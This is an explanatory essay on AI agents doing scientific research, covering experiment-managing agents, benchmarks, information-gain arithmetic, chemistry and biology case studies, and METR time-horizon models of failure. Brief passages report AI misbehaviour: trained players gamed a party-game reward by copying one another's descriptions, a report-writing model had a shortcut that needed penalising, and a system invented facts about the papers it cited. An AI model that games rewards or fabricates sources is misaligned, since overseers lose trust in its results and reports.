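Checking an experiment before it starts is not enough when it takes days, because machines crash and early results can change the plan. *AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that trains language models and includes agents to manage the experiments. A *leader* agent plans the experiments and writes an instruction document for each, with its purpose, settings, time limit and a place for the results. *Worker* agents run them on separate servers. If a job crashes, the harness immediately wakes the worker to look for the cause.

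In the main case study, a researcher asked for the smallest batch size that would still train a model efficiently on competition mathematics. Batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each weight update. The researcher also asked whether the length limit on the model's answers affected the result. The leader first tried batches of 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 3, 16, 32 and 64, and finally changed the length limit. Fu and colleagues report 19 jobs over about three days, although the published record lists only 16. When one run stopped halfway, the worker saved the partial results and the agents arranged a new run without human help.

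The management of the experiments was impressive, but the statistics were weaker. With answers limited to 10,000 tokens, the leader named 16 as the best batch size because it scored 53.33 per cent, compared with 51.67 for 32 and 50 for 64. There were only 30 test problems, so the gap between 16 and 32 is equal to half a problem. The first four runs started from the same model, yet their scores before any training ranged from 38.33 to 48.33 per cent. If chance can move the score by 10 points, these results cannot show that 16 is better than 32. The conclusion that a limit of 8,000 tokens is too short has better support, since scores fell by 13 to 18 points.

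In another case, an agent built a complete training program from a description of a party game in which players describe a secret word and try to identify a spy who has a different one. The average reward rose from 0.73 to 0.96, but when Fu and colleagues read the games, they found that players were largely copying one another's descriptions, which the scoring did not penalise. After the researchers changed the scoring, the average reward started at about −0.10 and took around 90 training steps to reach 0.90. Every tool had worked as specified, but the agent had no built-in safeguard against this kind of mistake.

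When the team trained a model to write financial reports using 19 search and data tools, it blocked another shortcut by deducting a full point from reports written without any tool calls and half a point from those written with only one or two. After training, the model's score on DeepResearch Bench, a separate test of research reports, rose from 0.127 to 0.476. This suggests that training can greatly improve how a model gathers and uses evidence, but penalizing too few calls does not ensure that the model makes the right ones.

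### One agent or several?

The simplest design gives one agent all the tools. That agent receives every result, so it can compare a detail from a database with one from a simulation. But the tool descriptions take up space in its context. AppWorld, a test in which agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps, has about 450 available functions. If each description took 200 tokens, the full list would use 90,000 tokens before the agent did any work. If an orchestrator assigns the work to specialist agents instead, each specialist needs only the descriptions of its own tools, but the orchestrator depends on what they report.

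Kim, Gu and colleagues compared the two designs in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), giving single agents and several kinds of team the same tools and token budgets. Teams with a coordinator did much better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did worse than the single agent. Coordination especially hurt performance on tasks with many tools, because messages between agents used up tokens that they could have used for the task itself.

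These were not scientific investigations, but the pattern makes sense for the tyre-additive chain. Separate agents could run the 200 simulations in parallel. A single agent should probably decide whether the measured rates are comparable and whether the statistical model covers the new compounds, because those decisions depend on details from every earlier step. AgentJet divides the work roughly this way, with workers running experiments and the leader interpreting them.

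The tests of AiScientist, Arbor and JANUS do not settle whether dividing the work among agents helps in machine-learning research, because these systems also differ in memory and instructions from the single agents they were compared with.

Specialists can also be separately trained models. Fu and colleagues trained a small model on AppWorld and mathematics together, and compared it with models trained on only one of them. Near the end of training, the mixed model averaged 0.58 on AppWorld and 0.75 in mathematics, compared with 0.68 and 0.80 for the specialists. But the mixed model practised each task on half as many examples per step, so it may have needed more training.

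### Tests on scientific work

The most useful recent test is Terminal-Bench-Science, led by researchers at Stanford University. An agent receives data, software and a command line, and has to produce work that a program can check, such as an analysis, a simulation or a proof. According to Terminal-Bench's announcement, scientists proposed 920 tasks based on research practice, and 70 became tasks in the first release.

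In one task, the agent must identify cell types in images of melanoma tumours, map the tumour boundaries and compare immune cells in patients who did and did not respond to treatment. In another, it must locate a crack in a real object by combining inspection data with an engineering simulation. Others involve classifying how lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drain and proving a mathematical inequality in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. Several of these tasks require a chain of methods, so an agent cannot succeed just by recalling a fact.

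When the test came out in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 30 per cent. Scores were low partly because reviewers selected tasks that the best models of the time could not easily solve. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, reached 68.1 per cent, according to the leaderboard on the *Terminal-Bench-Science* page of Snorkel AI, one of the test's sponsors. The Next Web (2026) reported a figure of 64.6 per cent from OpenAI on what appears to be the same test. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded in each area, as listed on the leaderboard in late October.

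| Area | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 59.6 | 54.4 | 29.8 |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 27.5 |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 79.2 | 62.5 | 45.8 |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 80.4 | 76.5 | 25.5 |
| Engineering sciences | 9 | 70.4 | 63.0 | 29.6 |
| All tasks | 70 | 68.1 | 63.3 | 30.0 |

The improvement is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the overall scores is only about 3 points. Differences between areas are less certain, especially in Earth sciences, which has only eight tasks. Each model tried every task three times, so 68.1 per cent means 143 successes in 210 attempts. A scientist who wanted to leave an agent unsupervised would need to know how many tasks it solved every time, which could be anywhere from 3 to 47 with that total.

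On 17 November, OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra when partly completed work earned credit. When only completed assignments count, Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 38.2 per cent and GPT-6 Astra second with 34.2 per cent, but has no figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even strong agents therefore fail to complete most of these assignments, but the test covers professional work in general, so its results are limited evidence about research.

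Neither test shows that an agent can choose tools across distant disciplines. Terminal-Bench-Science covers five areas, but each task counts towards only one. Some tasks combine methods from different subjects, such as image analysis and medicine, but the scientist who wrote the task has already decided that they belong together.

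## Do they propose experiments worth running?

In laboratory research, unlike in the ready-made tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, somebody has to decide after every result what to find out next. General AI systems make this choice harder in one respect, because they can suggest far more experiments than anyone could run. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, argues that the search for useful molecules is not held back by a lack of ideas. Similarly, Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's co-scientist, told Buntz (2025), in *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, that the constraint is shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run.

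### What an experiment is worth

An experiment is worth more if its result is likely to change what researchers believe. The standard measure of this is *expected information gain*. To calculate it, researchers list the competing hypotheses, give each a probability, and estimate how likely each result would be if each hypothesis were true. Their uncertainty before the experiment is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*h*) log₂ *p*(*h*)

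where *p*(*h*) is the probability of hypothesis *h* and the sum covers all the hypotheses. The unit is the bit. Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit of uncertainty, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain (EIG) is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the experiment:

EIG = *H* − Σ *p*(*y*) *H*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the overall probability of result *y*, and *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty left after it.

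If two hypotheses are equally likely and a test is positive 90 per cent of the time under the first and 10 per cent under the second, a positive result raises the probability of the first to 90 per cent and a negative one lowers it to 10. Either result reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of about 0.53 bits. If the test is instead positive 60 per cent of the time under the first hypothesis and 50 per cent under the second, a positive result raises the probability of the first only to about 55 per cent and a negative one lowers it to about 44. The expected gain is then 0.007 bits, so researchers would need more than 70 such tests to learn as much as from one test of the first kind.

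Weak tests are easy to propose because they often sound sensible. The coho researchers could have kept measuring metals in the gills of dying fish, but they would have expected to find metals there whether the metals were the poison or just came off the same roads as the poison. Putting healthy fish into artificial runoff distinguished between the two possibilities.

The formula covers only the hypotheses on the list, and no early list for the coho deaths included an unknown product of a tyre additive. It also ignores the time and money an experiment takes, so a laboratory might reasonably prefer a quick test that gains 0.3 bits to a month-long one that gains 0.5. And researchers sometimes want a better procedure more than an explanation. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a procedure for copying pieces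 of DNA. OpenAI measured success by the procedure's efficiency, which it says rose 79-fold.

AI systems chose experiments this way before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Adam, a robot that Ross King and his colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in formal logic, selected experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. All of its hypotheses had to fit one formal description of yeast biology. A general model can propose ideas in almost any field, but it usually ranks them without calculating how much a test would reveal.

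### An additive for a difficult reaction

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a three-month project with Molecule.one, a company that runs an automated chemistry laboratory. The partners connected OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI, which plans and runs experiments in the laboratory. They worked on Chan–Lam coupling, a copper-assisted reaction that joins a carbon atom in one molecule to a nitrogen atom in another. Many medicines contain carbon–nitrogen bonds, but the reaction gives little product when it joins boronic acids to primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds used in antimicrobial and cancer drugs.

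In each prompt, chemists asked GPT-5.4 whether a broad strategy might improve a class of reactions. The model then generated and ranked thousands of proposals in three phases. After each phase, the chemists read the highest-ranked proposals and guided the next one, at one point telling the model to keep the starting materials fixed and vary the conditions. They then chose four proposals to test in the laboratory. The one that OpenAI has described in detail was to add mild oxidants, such as the compound TEMPO.

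Maria turned the proposal into detailed instructions, and the chemists made small corrections. The largest ruled out the solvent DMSO, which they feared would react with the stronger oxidants included for comparison. The chemists also helped prepare reagents and gave final approval for each experiment. The first round compared ten oxidants, and TEMPO stood out. GPT-5.4 analysed the results and proposed a second, narrower round, which showed that a much cheaper relative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked almost as well.

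Across 10,080 reactions, the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent of the theoretical maximum, which is still low. The share of reactions that yielded more than 30 per cent rose from 15.6 to 37.5 per cent. The chemists then repeated the reactions for 14 pairs of starting materials by hand at a larger scale. TEMPO improved the yield for 11 pairs and more than doubled it for eight, so the improvement is real for most of the 14.

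The chemists set the goal of improving the reaction, but Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, said in an interview that GPT-5.4 chose the sulfonamides and proposed the hypothesis about TEMPO (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*).

*The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, by Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, gives the best account of why it succeeded. Chemists already used TEMPO with Chan–Lam coupling, but as a probe to find out whether the reaction involved radicals (molecules with an unpaired electron). In related reactions, they used it as an oxidant. GPT-5.4 appears to have connected the two uses, but in its written reasoning it described TEMPO as an uncertain probe and called it doubtful that TEMPO would raise yields. Jastrzębski thinks that with fewer experiments available, the model would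 probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the discovery.

The result therefore depended heavily on the laboratory's capacity. Molecule.one has reported running 12,000 reactions a week. At that rate, the whole project would take less than a week of machine time. A chemist with the same laboratory and ten oxidants would presumably have noticed TEMPO too. The model's contribution was to put TEMPO on the list, a choice that the four outside chemists who reviewed the work considered new.

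Older search methods work very well once someone has listed the options. *Heuristic Data-Driven Evolution of Synergistic Cobalt (IV)-Enamine Catalysis* describes a search that found a good set of reaction conditions among more than a million possibilities in 63 experiments. It used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that picks each experiment based on the results so far. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a mobile robot that improved a light-driven catalyst sixfold in eight days and 688 experiments. Neither search could add an ingredient that nobody had listed. To measure what GPT-5.4 added, researchers would have to run the same number of reactions with additives chosen by chemists and with additives chosen at random from a catalogue.

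The other three proposals were also tested in the laboratory, where two held up and one failed, although analysis was still under way in June. The chemists had picked all four proposals from a shortlist, so the success rate of three in four reflects their judgement as well as the model's.

When the partners announced the result, independent laboratories had not yet reproduced it, which OpenAI described as the stronger test. The four outside chemists had read the paper but had not repeated the experiments, though the protocols are public and others can try. Byrski told Buntz that Molecule.one had no plans to release the raw data from the automated reactions, which makes the averages harder to check.

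### 384 experiments with the same flaw

In October 2026, Molecule.one connected Maria to a newer general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to find a "one-pot" reaction, in which all the steps take place in a single container. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the system took three days to develop the idea of removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks are joined by a bond between carbon atoms. Maria then took half an hour to choose conditions for 384 experiments, each with two starting compounds, and chemists adjusted the plan before the robots started.

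The intermediate products formed, but they did not lose the nitrogen atom as planned. The chemists found that two ingredients present in nearly all 384 experiments were incompatible, which they had not noticed beforehand and the system had not flagged. One experiment did not contain the problematic ingredient, and it worked. The chemists, Gemini and Maria started from it to design a new series with a different ingredient and other changes to the conditions. Of the next 96 attempts, 37 succeeded. In the last round, the team ran seven reactions entirely in one pot, and six gave the intended product.

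A large batch of experiments can yield little more information than a small one if they might all share a flaw. Suppose that an idea for a reaction has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each experiment has a 30 per cent chance of working, and if it is wrong, none will work. Ten independent experiments then have an expected information gain of 0.91 bits, close to the maximum of 1. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that an ingredient used in every experiment blocks the reaction, the gain from ten experiments falls to 0.58 bits. Running 384 raises it only to 0.61, because they will all fail if the ingredient is bad. After 384 failures, the idea would still have about a one in six chance of being right.

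Varying the experiments helps much more here than running more of them. If the chemists split the 384 experiments into four groups with different ingredients, each with its own 20 per cent chance of a flaw, the expected information gain rises to 0.99 bits. In the real project, the team learned more about the idea from the one experiment without the problematic ingredient than from hundreds of the others.

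The chemists would probably have found the fault sooner if they had first mixed only the shared ingredients, or run a dozen varied reactions before committing to the full plan. The 384 lost reactions took up only about five hours in Molecule.one's laboratory, at 12,000 reactions a week. In the coho search, a plan with a shared flaw could have used up a whole spawning season.

Reports differ on who chose the research question. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* says the researchers told the system to find a way of removing a nitrogen atom. According to PLN Pskov's *ИИ и роботизированная лаборатория за месяц открыли новую химическую реакцию* and UA.News, they asked only for a promising direction, and the system came up with the nitrogen idea. If the first version is right, people had already supplied the most original part of the work.

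By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked with a broad range of starting compounds. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* lists the resulting preprint, written with Google DeepMind, and gives the project's length as 31 days. The researchers reported that the AI had invented facts about papers it cited, and they do not think it is ready to run experiments unsupervised. Only the team has repeated the work so far, so the result counts as *shown once*.

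### Yeast and a useful failure

Ross King's group, now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has built a successor to Adam that includes a language model. Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026) describes it as carrying out the full scientific process with minimal human input. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, the researchers assembled about 60,000 known relationships in yeast biology. They used a method called inductive logic programming to find patterns in these relationships and express them as explicit rules. The system combined the rules with measurements of the chemicals in yeast cells to produce 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

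The researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids. The language model designed the experiments to fit the limits of the equipment and wrote instructions for the robots, which added the amino acids to yeast under various chemical stresses. Some results were unexpected. Arginine made caffeine much more harmful to the yeast than their separate effects would suggest. Other predictions failed, including one that arginine would protect yeast from lithium.

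The most interesting result came after an experiment did not support the system's prediction that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid by a particular mechanism. The researchers fed the new measurements back into the system, where a statistical model ranked other chemicals that might explain resistance. The ranking pointed to aminoadipate, which yeast cells produce when they make or break down lysine. In the follow-up experiment, growth under formic acid improved by about 7 per cent for each additional millimole per litre of aminoadipate. The researchers believe nobody had shown this effect before.

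The system also avoided at least one experiment that was likely to yield almost no new information. It had hypothesized that proline affects resistance to formic acid, but its database already held the relevant measurements, because an earlier experiment had used proline as a control. Those measurements contradicted the hypothesis, so the system gave the experiment a low priority.

People decided what the system would study, set its safety limits, carried sample plates between machines and refilled supplies. The general model also contributed less to the ideas than the phrase "AI scientist" suggests. Logic programming produced the original hypotheses, and a regression, a standard statistical method, led to aminoadipate. For the first round, it might have been enough to have a robot test every combination, since sixteen amino acids and the four stresses mentioned here (caffeine, spermine,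 lithium and formic acid) make only 64. Those tests would have missed aminoadipate unless somebody had thought to include it.

The study passed peer review at the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, but no other laboratory appears to have repeated the aminoadipate experiment. The researchers hope future versions will choose the experiments expected to provide the most new information, as Adam was designed to do within its much smaller range of hypotheses.

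### Robin and the search for an eye drug

Dry age-related macular degeneration is a major cause of blindness in rich countries. Ghareeb and Chang (2025) report in *Robin* that an AI system from the non-profit FutureHouse found a possible drug for it. The system, also called Robin, combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data. Based on the literature, it proposed treating the disease by helping a layer of cells behind the retina engulf and clear away waste. It then suggested drugs that might do this. People tested some of them, and Robin interpreted the data and proposed what to try next.

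Robin listed 30 candidate drugs, and the researchers tested the top five. After several rounds, two drugs looked promising, including ripasudil, which doctors already use for other purposes. An article on the South African site Stuff, by a dean of computing at RMIT University, says that human scientists overrode several of Robin's proposed experiments and that its data analysis relied heavily on prompts written by people.

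Ghareeb and Chang call ripasudil "a novel treatment" in their summary, which is a stronger claim than laboratory tests can justify. They also write that nobody had proposed it for this disease before. That makes the proposal a new combination of existing knowledge, much like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's, although Swanson's idea was later tested in patients.

Robin chose the approach to treating a disease that people had picked. It is hard to judge whether it chose well without knowing how many drugs selected in some other way would have passed the same laboratory test. The article on Stuff raises this problem with the cancer drugs proposed by Google's co-scientist, whose developers did not compare them with the suggestions of older, specialised software for finding new uses for drugs. King's group did attempt such a comparison for Eve, a robot it built to look for drugs.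 According to *Genesis* (2024), an economic model showed that letting Eve select compounds was better than standard screening. The developers made this calculation themselves, but it is the right kind of comparison for judging Eve's choices.

*Nature* published the work on Robin in 2026. Ripasudil is an existing drug, so other laboratories could repeat the tests fairly easily, but none appears to have done so yet. Robin's finding is therefore also rated *shown once*.

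### Ideas that look better than they are

These four projects are successes that their developers chose to publish. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si et al., 2025) reports a controlled experiment that gives a better idea of how AI proposals do in general. In an earlier study, experts had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, without knowing which were which. In the new study, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from the model, and reviewers rated the finished projects.

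The model's ideas lost much more than the experts' ideas did. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) sets out the changes in the average ratings, in points:

| Rating | AI ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, the AI ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas scored 4.83. Afterwards the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a gap small enough to be chance, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage but not that they were worse.

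Si and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the researchers had altered the ideas while carrying them out. They think the main reason is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess how its experiments will turn out, while reviewers of a finished project can see the results. The way the system selected its ideas may have added to the problem. It generated about 4,000 ideas for each topic and ranked them in a tournament, and the most impressive of thousands of proposals will tend to include many that look better than they are. GPT-5.4's chemistry proposals went through a similar selection, which is a good reason to test them in a laboratory before concluding that they are good.

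Models have improved a lot since that study, but nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 models. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of ideas that models generate with the range found in published papers, but does not carry any of them out. The 2025 result may therefore be out of date, though the problem with judging ideas without carrying them out applies to people's ideas as well.

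### Choosing the next experiment

Choosing a good experiment depends on reading the last result correctly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw data from biology laboratories. Earlier tests often used charts that scientists had selected for publication. Everyday laboratory work also produces failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory observations, and an agent that misreads them will choose its next experiment for the wrong reason. The announcement describes the improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and where models still fall short. Even an agent that reads every image correctly, however, may not know which experiment to run next.

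OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) presents a broader test that is meant to reflect more of a researcher's work, including designing difficult experiments and deciding how to proceed when the evidence is incomplete. Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research* reports that OpenAI's best model as of June, before GPT-6 Astra came out, failed 63.9 per cent of it.

The most direct test of how agents choose experiments is *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs. *LabBench* draws 20 decisions from the records of laboratories that work on drugs and genetics. An agent receives everything the laboratory knew at the time and has to say what to do next. Biologists checked the tasks, and each task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

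GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. The five agents did best at identifying what a measurement was, meeting 47 per cent of those criteria on average. They met 21 per cent of the criteria that required them to choose, commit to or rank something. On the 70 criteria about designing experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 9 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra met 3 per cent. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

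In one task, a compound that killed cells also strongly activated NF-κB, a system of proteins that helps control how cells respond to stress. Nobody had tested whether NF-κB was causing the deaths or was merely active at the same time. Four of the five agents designed an experiment that would settle this, because the two explanations predict different results, but they ranked it second.

Reilly and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint to prioritize the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander. Its score on the task rose from 20 to 75 per cent. They also gave it a one-sentence hint for each of four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, pointing to evidence the model already had. With these hints, it made all five decisions correctly. They conclude that the model has the necessary knowledge but does not reliably use it.

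That reading is plausible, but the hints showed where to look, which is a large part of choosing an experiment. A scientist who could write such a hint would often already know what to do. A general instruction to look for the test that best distinguishes between the explanations might help more, because people could give it without knowing the answer.

The test is also small. Each agent tried each task once, and the hinted tasks had one run each. The company reworked tasks that a model solved too easily, which lowers the scores, and it sells the kind of data that might raise them. The laboratory's decision counts as the correct answer, although laboratories sometimes choose badly. For example, an agent would have lost marks for proposing to filter the coho runoff a year earlier than the real team did.

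## How does the chance of failure grow with the length of the work?

*LabBench* scores one decision at a time. An investigation contains hundreds of decisions, calculations and measurements, and a mistake in any of them can spoil everything that follows. An agent that is nearly always right at each step can therefore fail at most long projects. How quickly its chance of success falls depends on how often it makes mistakes and how many of them are corrected, whether by the agent or by someone else.

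### A hundred steps

Suppose that a project has *n* steps, all of them necessary, and that an agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If mistakes at different steps are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that the whole project succeeds is

*p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰). It has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while an agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 693. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, although one can complete ten times as many steps as the other with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to warn that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

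Checks have a similar effect. If they find and repair a share *c* of the mistakes, the chance of success becomes

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

With 99 per cent accuracy per step and checks that repair 90 per cent of mistakes, the agent has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 steps. If the checks repair only half of the mistakes, the chance is 61 per cent.

Failure in real research can be less or more likely than these assumptions imply. The coho researchers believed for years that the syndrome affected only adult fish, but their project survived because later experiments corrected the mistake. Many of their failures were not mistakes, and some were informative. When the eleven known chemicals killed no fish, the team could rule them out as possible causes. But mistakes are often connected. An agent that accepted the wrong structure from the rubber literature would have carried it into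 every later step, and checking its work against the same literature would have confirmed the error. A check that catches 90 per cent of coding slips may catch almost no false assumptions.

### Measuring length in human time

The steps in a real project are hard to count, since reading a paper could be one step or fifty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on three sets of software and research tasks, then gave the tasks to AI agents. The tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that each model tried each task about eight times.

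METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates a model's success rate to the logarithm of the task's length. The curve has the form

1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the length of the task and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *T* is the 50 per cent time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *T*.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. This means that METR expects the model to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, though the model itself may finish much sooner. The model will also fail at some much shorter tasks, so METR publishes an 80 per cent horizon as well.

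The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks and a new harness. The estimates changed somewhat but generally stayed within the original margins of error.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR's curve describes the results without explaining them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in the time a human would take. This is the *p*ⁿ model with minutes as the steps, so the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. The 50 per cent horizon *T* is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

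2^(−*t*/*T*)

If an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, a 100-hour project lasts 6.25 half-lives, and the agent has a 1.3 per cent chance of finishing it. Its 80 per cent horizon is 16 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 5.2 hours. For 99 per cent reliability, tasks would have to be shorter than 14 minutes.

A constant failure rate also means that an agent's success so far doesn't make it less likely to fail later. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* points out that the half-life is the median time remaining from any starting point. An agent that had worked for 50 hours without a fatal error would still have only an even chance of getting through the next 16 hours without one.

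Measurements of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in early 2026, allow a rough check of Ord's constant-rate model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Mythos Preview a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80 per cent horizon as 4 hours. Both figures are below the 5.2 hours that Ord's model predicts, so Mythos Preview failed more often on fairly short tasks than a constant failure rate implies.

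Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts that the failure rate probably falls during a task. Agents therefore do worse than his first model predicts on tasks below the 50 per cent horizon, and better on tasks above it. The usual way to allow for this is a Weibull curve, which adds an exponent *k* to the formula:

2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the original model, and when *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. A *k* of about 0.69 fits both of METR's readings for Mythos, if its 50 per cent horizon is exactly 16 hours. METR's logistic curve can fit them too. The table shows how far apart the three curves are on longer tasks.

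| Length of task in human time | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 27% | 32% |
| 100 hours | 1% | 9% | 18% |

The second and third curves agree exactly at the two measured points, but one gives twice the chance of finishing a 100-hour project. Measurements on tasks of up to 16 hours are therefore weak evidence about how a system would do on a project of several months. On all three curves, though, a system with a 16-hour horizon would fail most 100-hour projects if it had to work alone.

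An agent's average failure rate can fall over time even if the risk within each task stays the same. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of failing in each hour on half of a set of tasks, and a 20 per cent chance on the other half, the average starts at 11 per cent an hour. After ten hours it has fallen to about 4 per cent, because most of the attempts still going are on the tasks that suit the model. The average horizon would then be a poor guide to any particular scientific project, because an agent might do much better than average in a field that suits it and much worse in another.

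### Beyond 16 hours

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos. The longest tasks in its original collection took people about 16 hours, so a higher estimate depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. A strong model also fails so few tasks that a few results can change the estimate a lot.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Information reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The length of such tasks reportedly doubles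 every 3.6 months.

If "can finish" has its usual meaning of a 50 per cent success rate and a working week is 40 hours, then under Ord's original model an agent would have an 18 per cent chance of completing a 100-hour project, up from 1.3 per cent. However, METR had to estimate how long people would need for the added tasks, so the new horizons are less reliable than those based on timed human work.

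The coho chemists spent more than two years on their separation procedure. For one person working full time, that is about 4,000 hours, or 100 half-lives of an agent with a 40-hour horizon. The constant-rate formula gives the agent about a 1 in 10^30 chance of success. A human project of that length would look almost as hopeless if nobody repaired the mistakes that people make every week. Long projects are possible because researchers keep finding errors and going back to fix them, so a system's ability to recover from its mistakes matters most over two years.

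### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

An uncorrected mistake can also make the next one more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed for a long task, so that the models only had to execute it. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, partly because the models were more likely to make mistakes when their own earlier errors were in the context window, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

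A hypothetical agent that makes mistakes at 1 per cent of steps will make an average of one mistake in 100 steps. If its error rate rises to 5 per cent after the first mistake, the average rises to about 2.5. The additional mistakes occur in projects that have already gone wrong, and they make it harder to trace the original cause.

Sinha and colleagues reported that larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Models that reasoned in writing before answering were much less affected, and could also complete much longer tasks in one go. Most leading models now reason this way, so the effect may be smaller than it was in 2025. Models can also lose information when the context window fills up, which is a separate problem that can combine with self-conditioning.

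These results and Ord's correction can both be true, even though self-conditioning should make the failure rate rise during a task. METR's figures combine many tasks of different difficulty, so the average failure rate can fall even while mistakes accumulate in individual attempts.

A harness could reduce self-conditioning by removing failed attempts from the context window, or by giving the work to a new agent with a clean account of it. But in research, the failed attempts may be the most informative part of the record, as they were when the coho team's artificial runoff did not make the fish ill. It would probably be best to keep the result and its explanation but remove the faulty working, which is possible only if someone has noticed the fault.

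### OpenAI's study of its own researchers

METR's tasks are tests with known answers, whereas OpenAI has published figures on the work that its own researchers give to coding agents. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) contained the first set of these figures and announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

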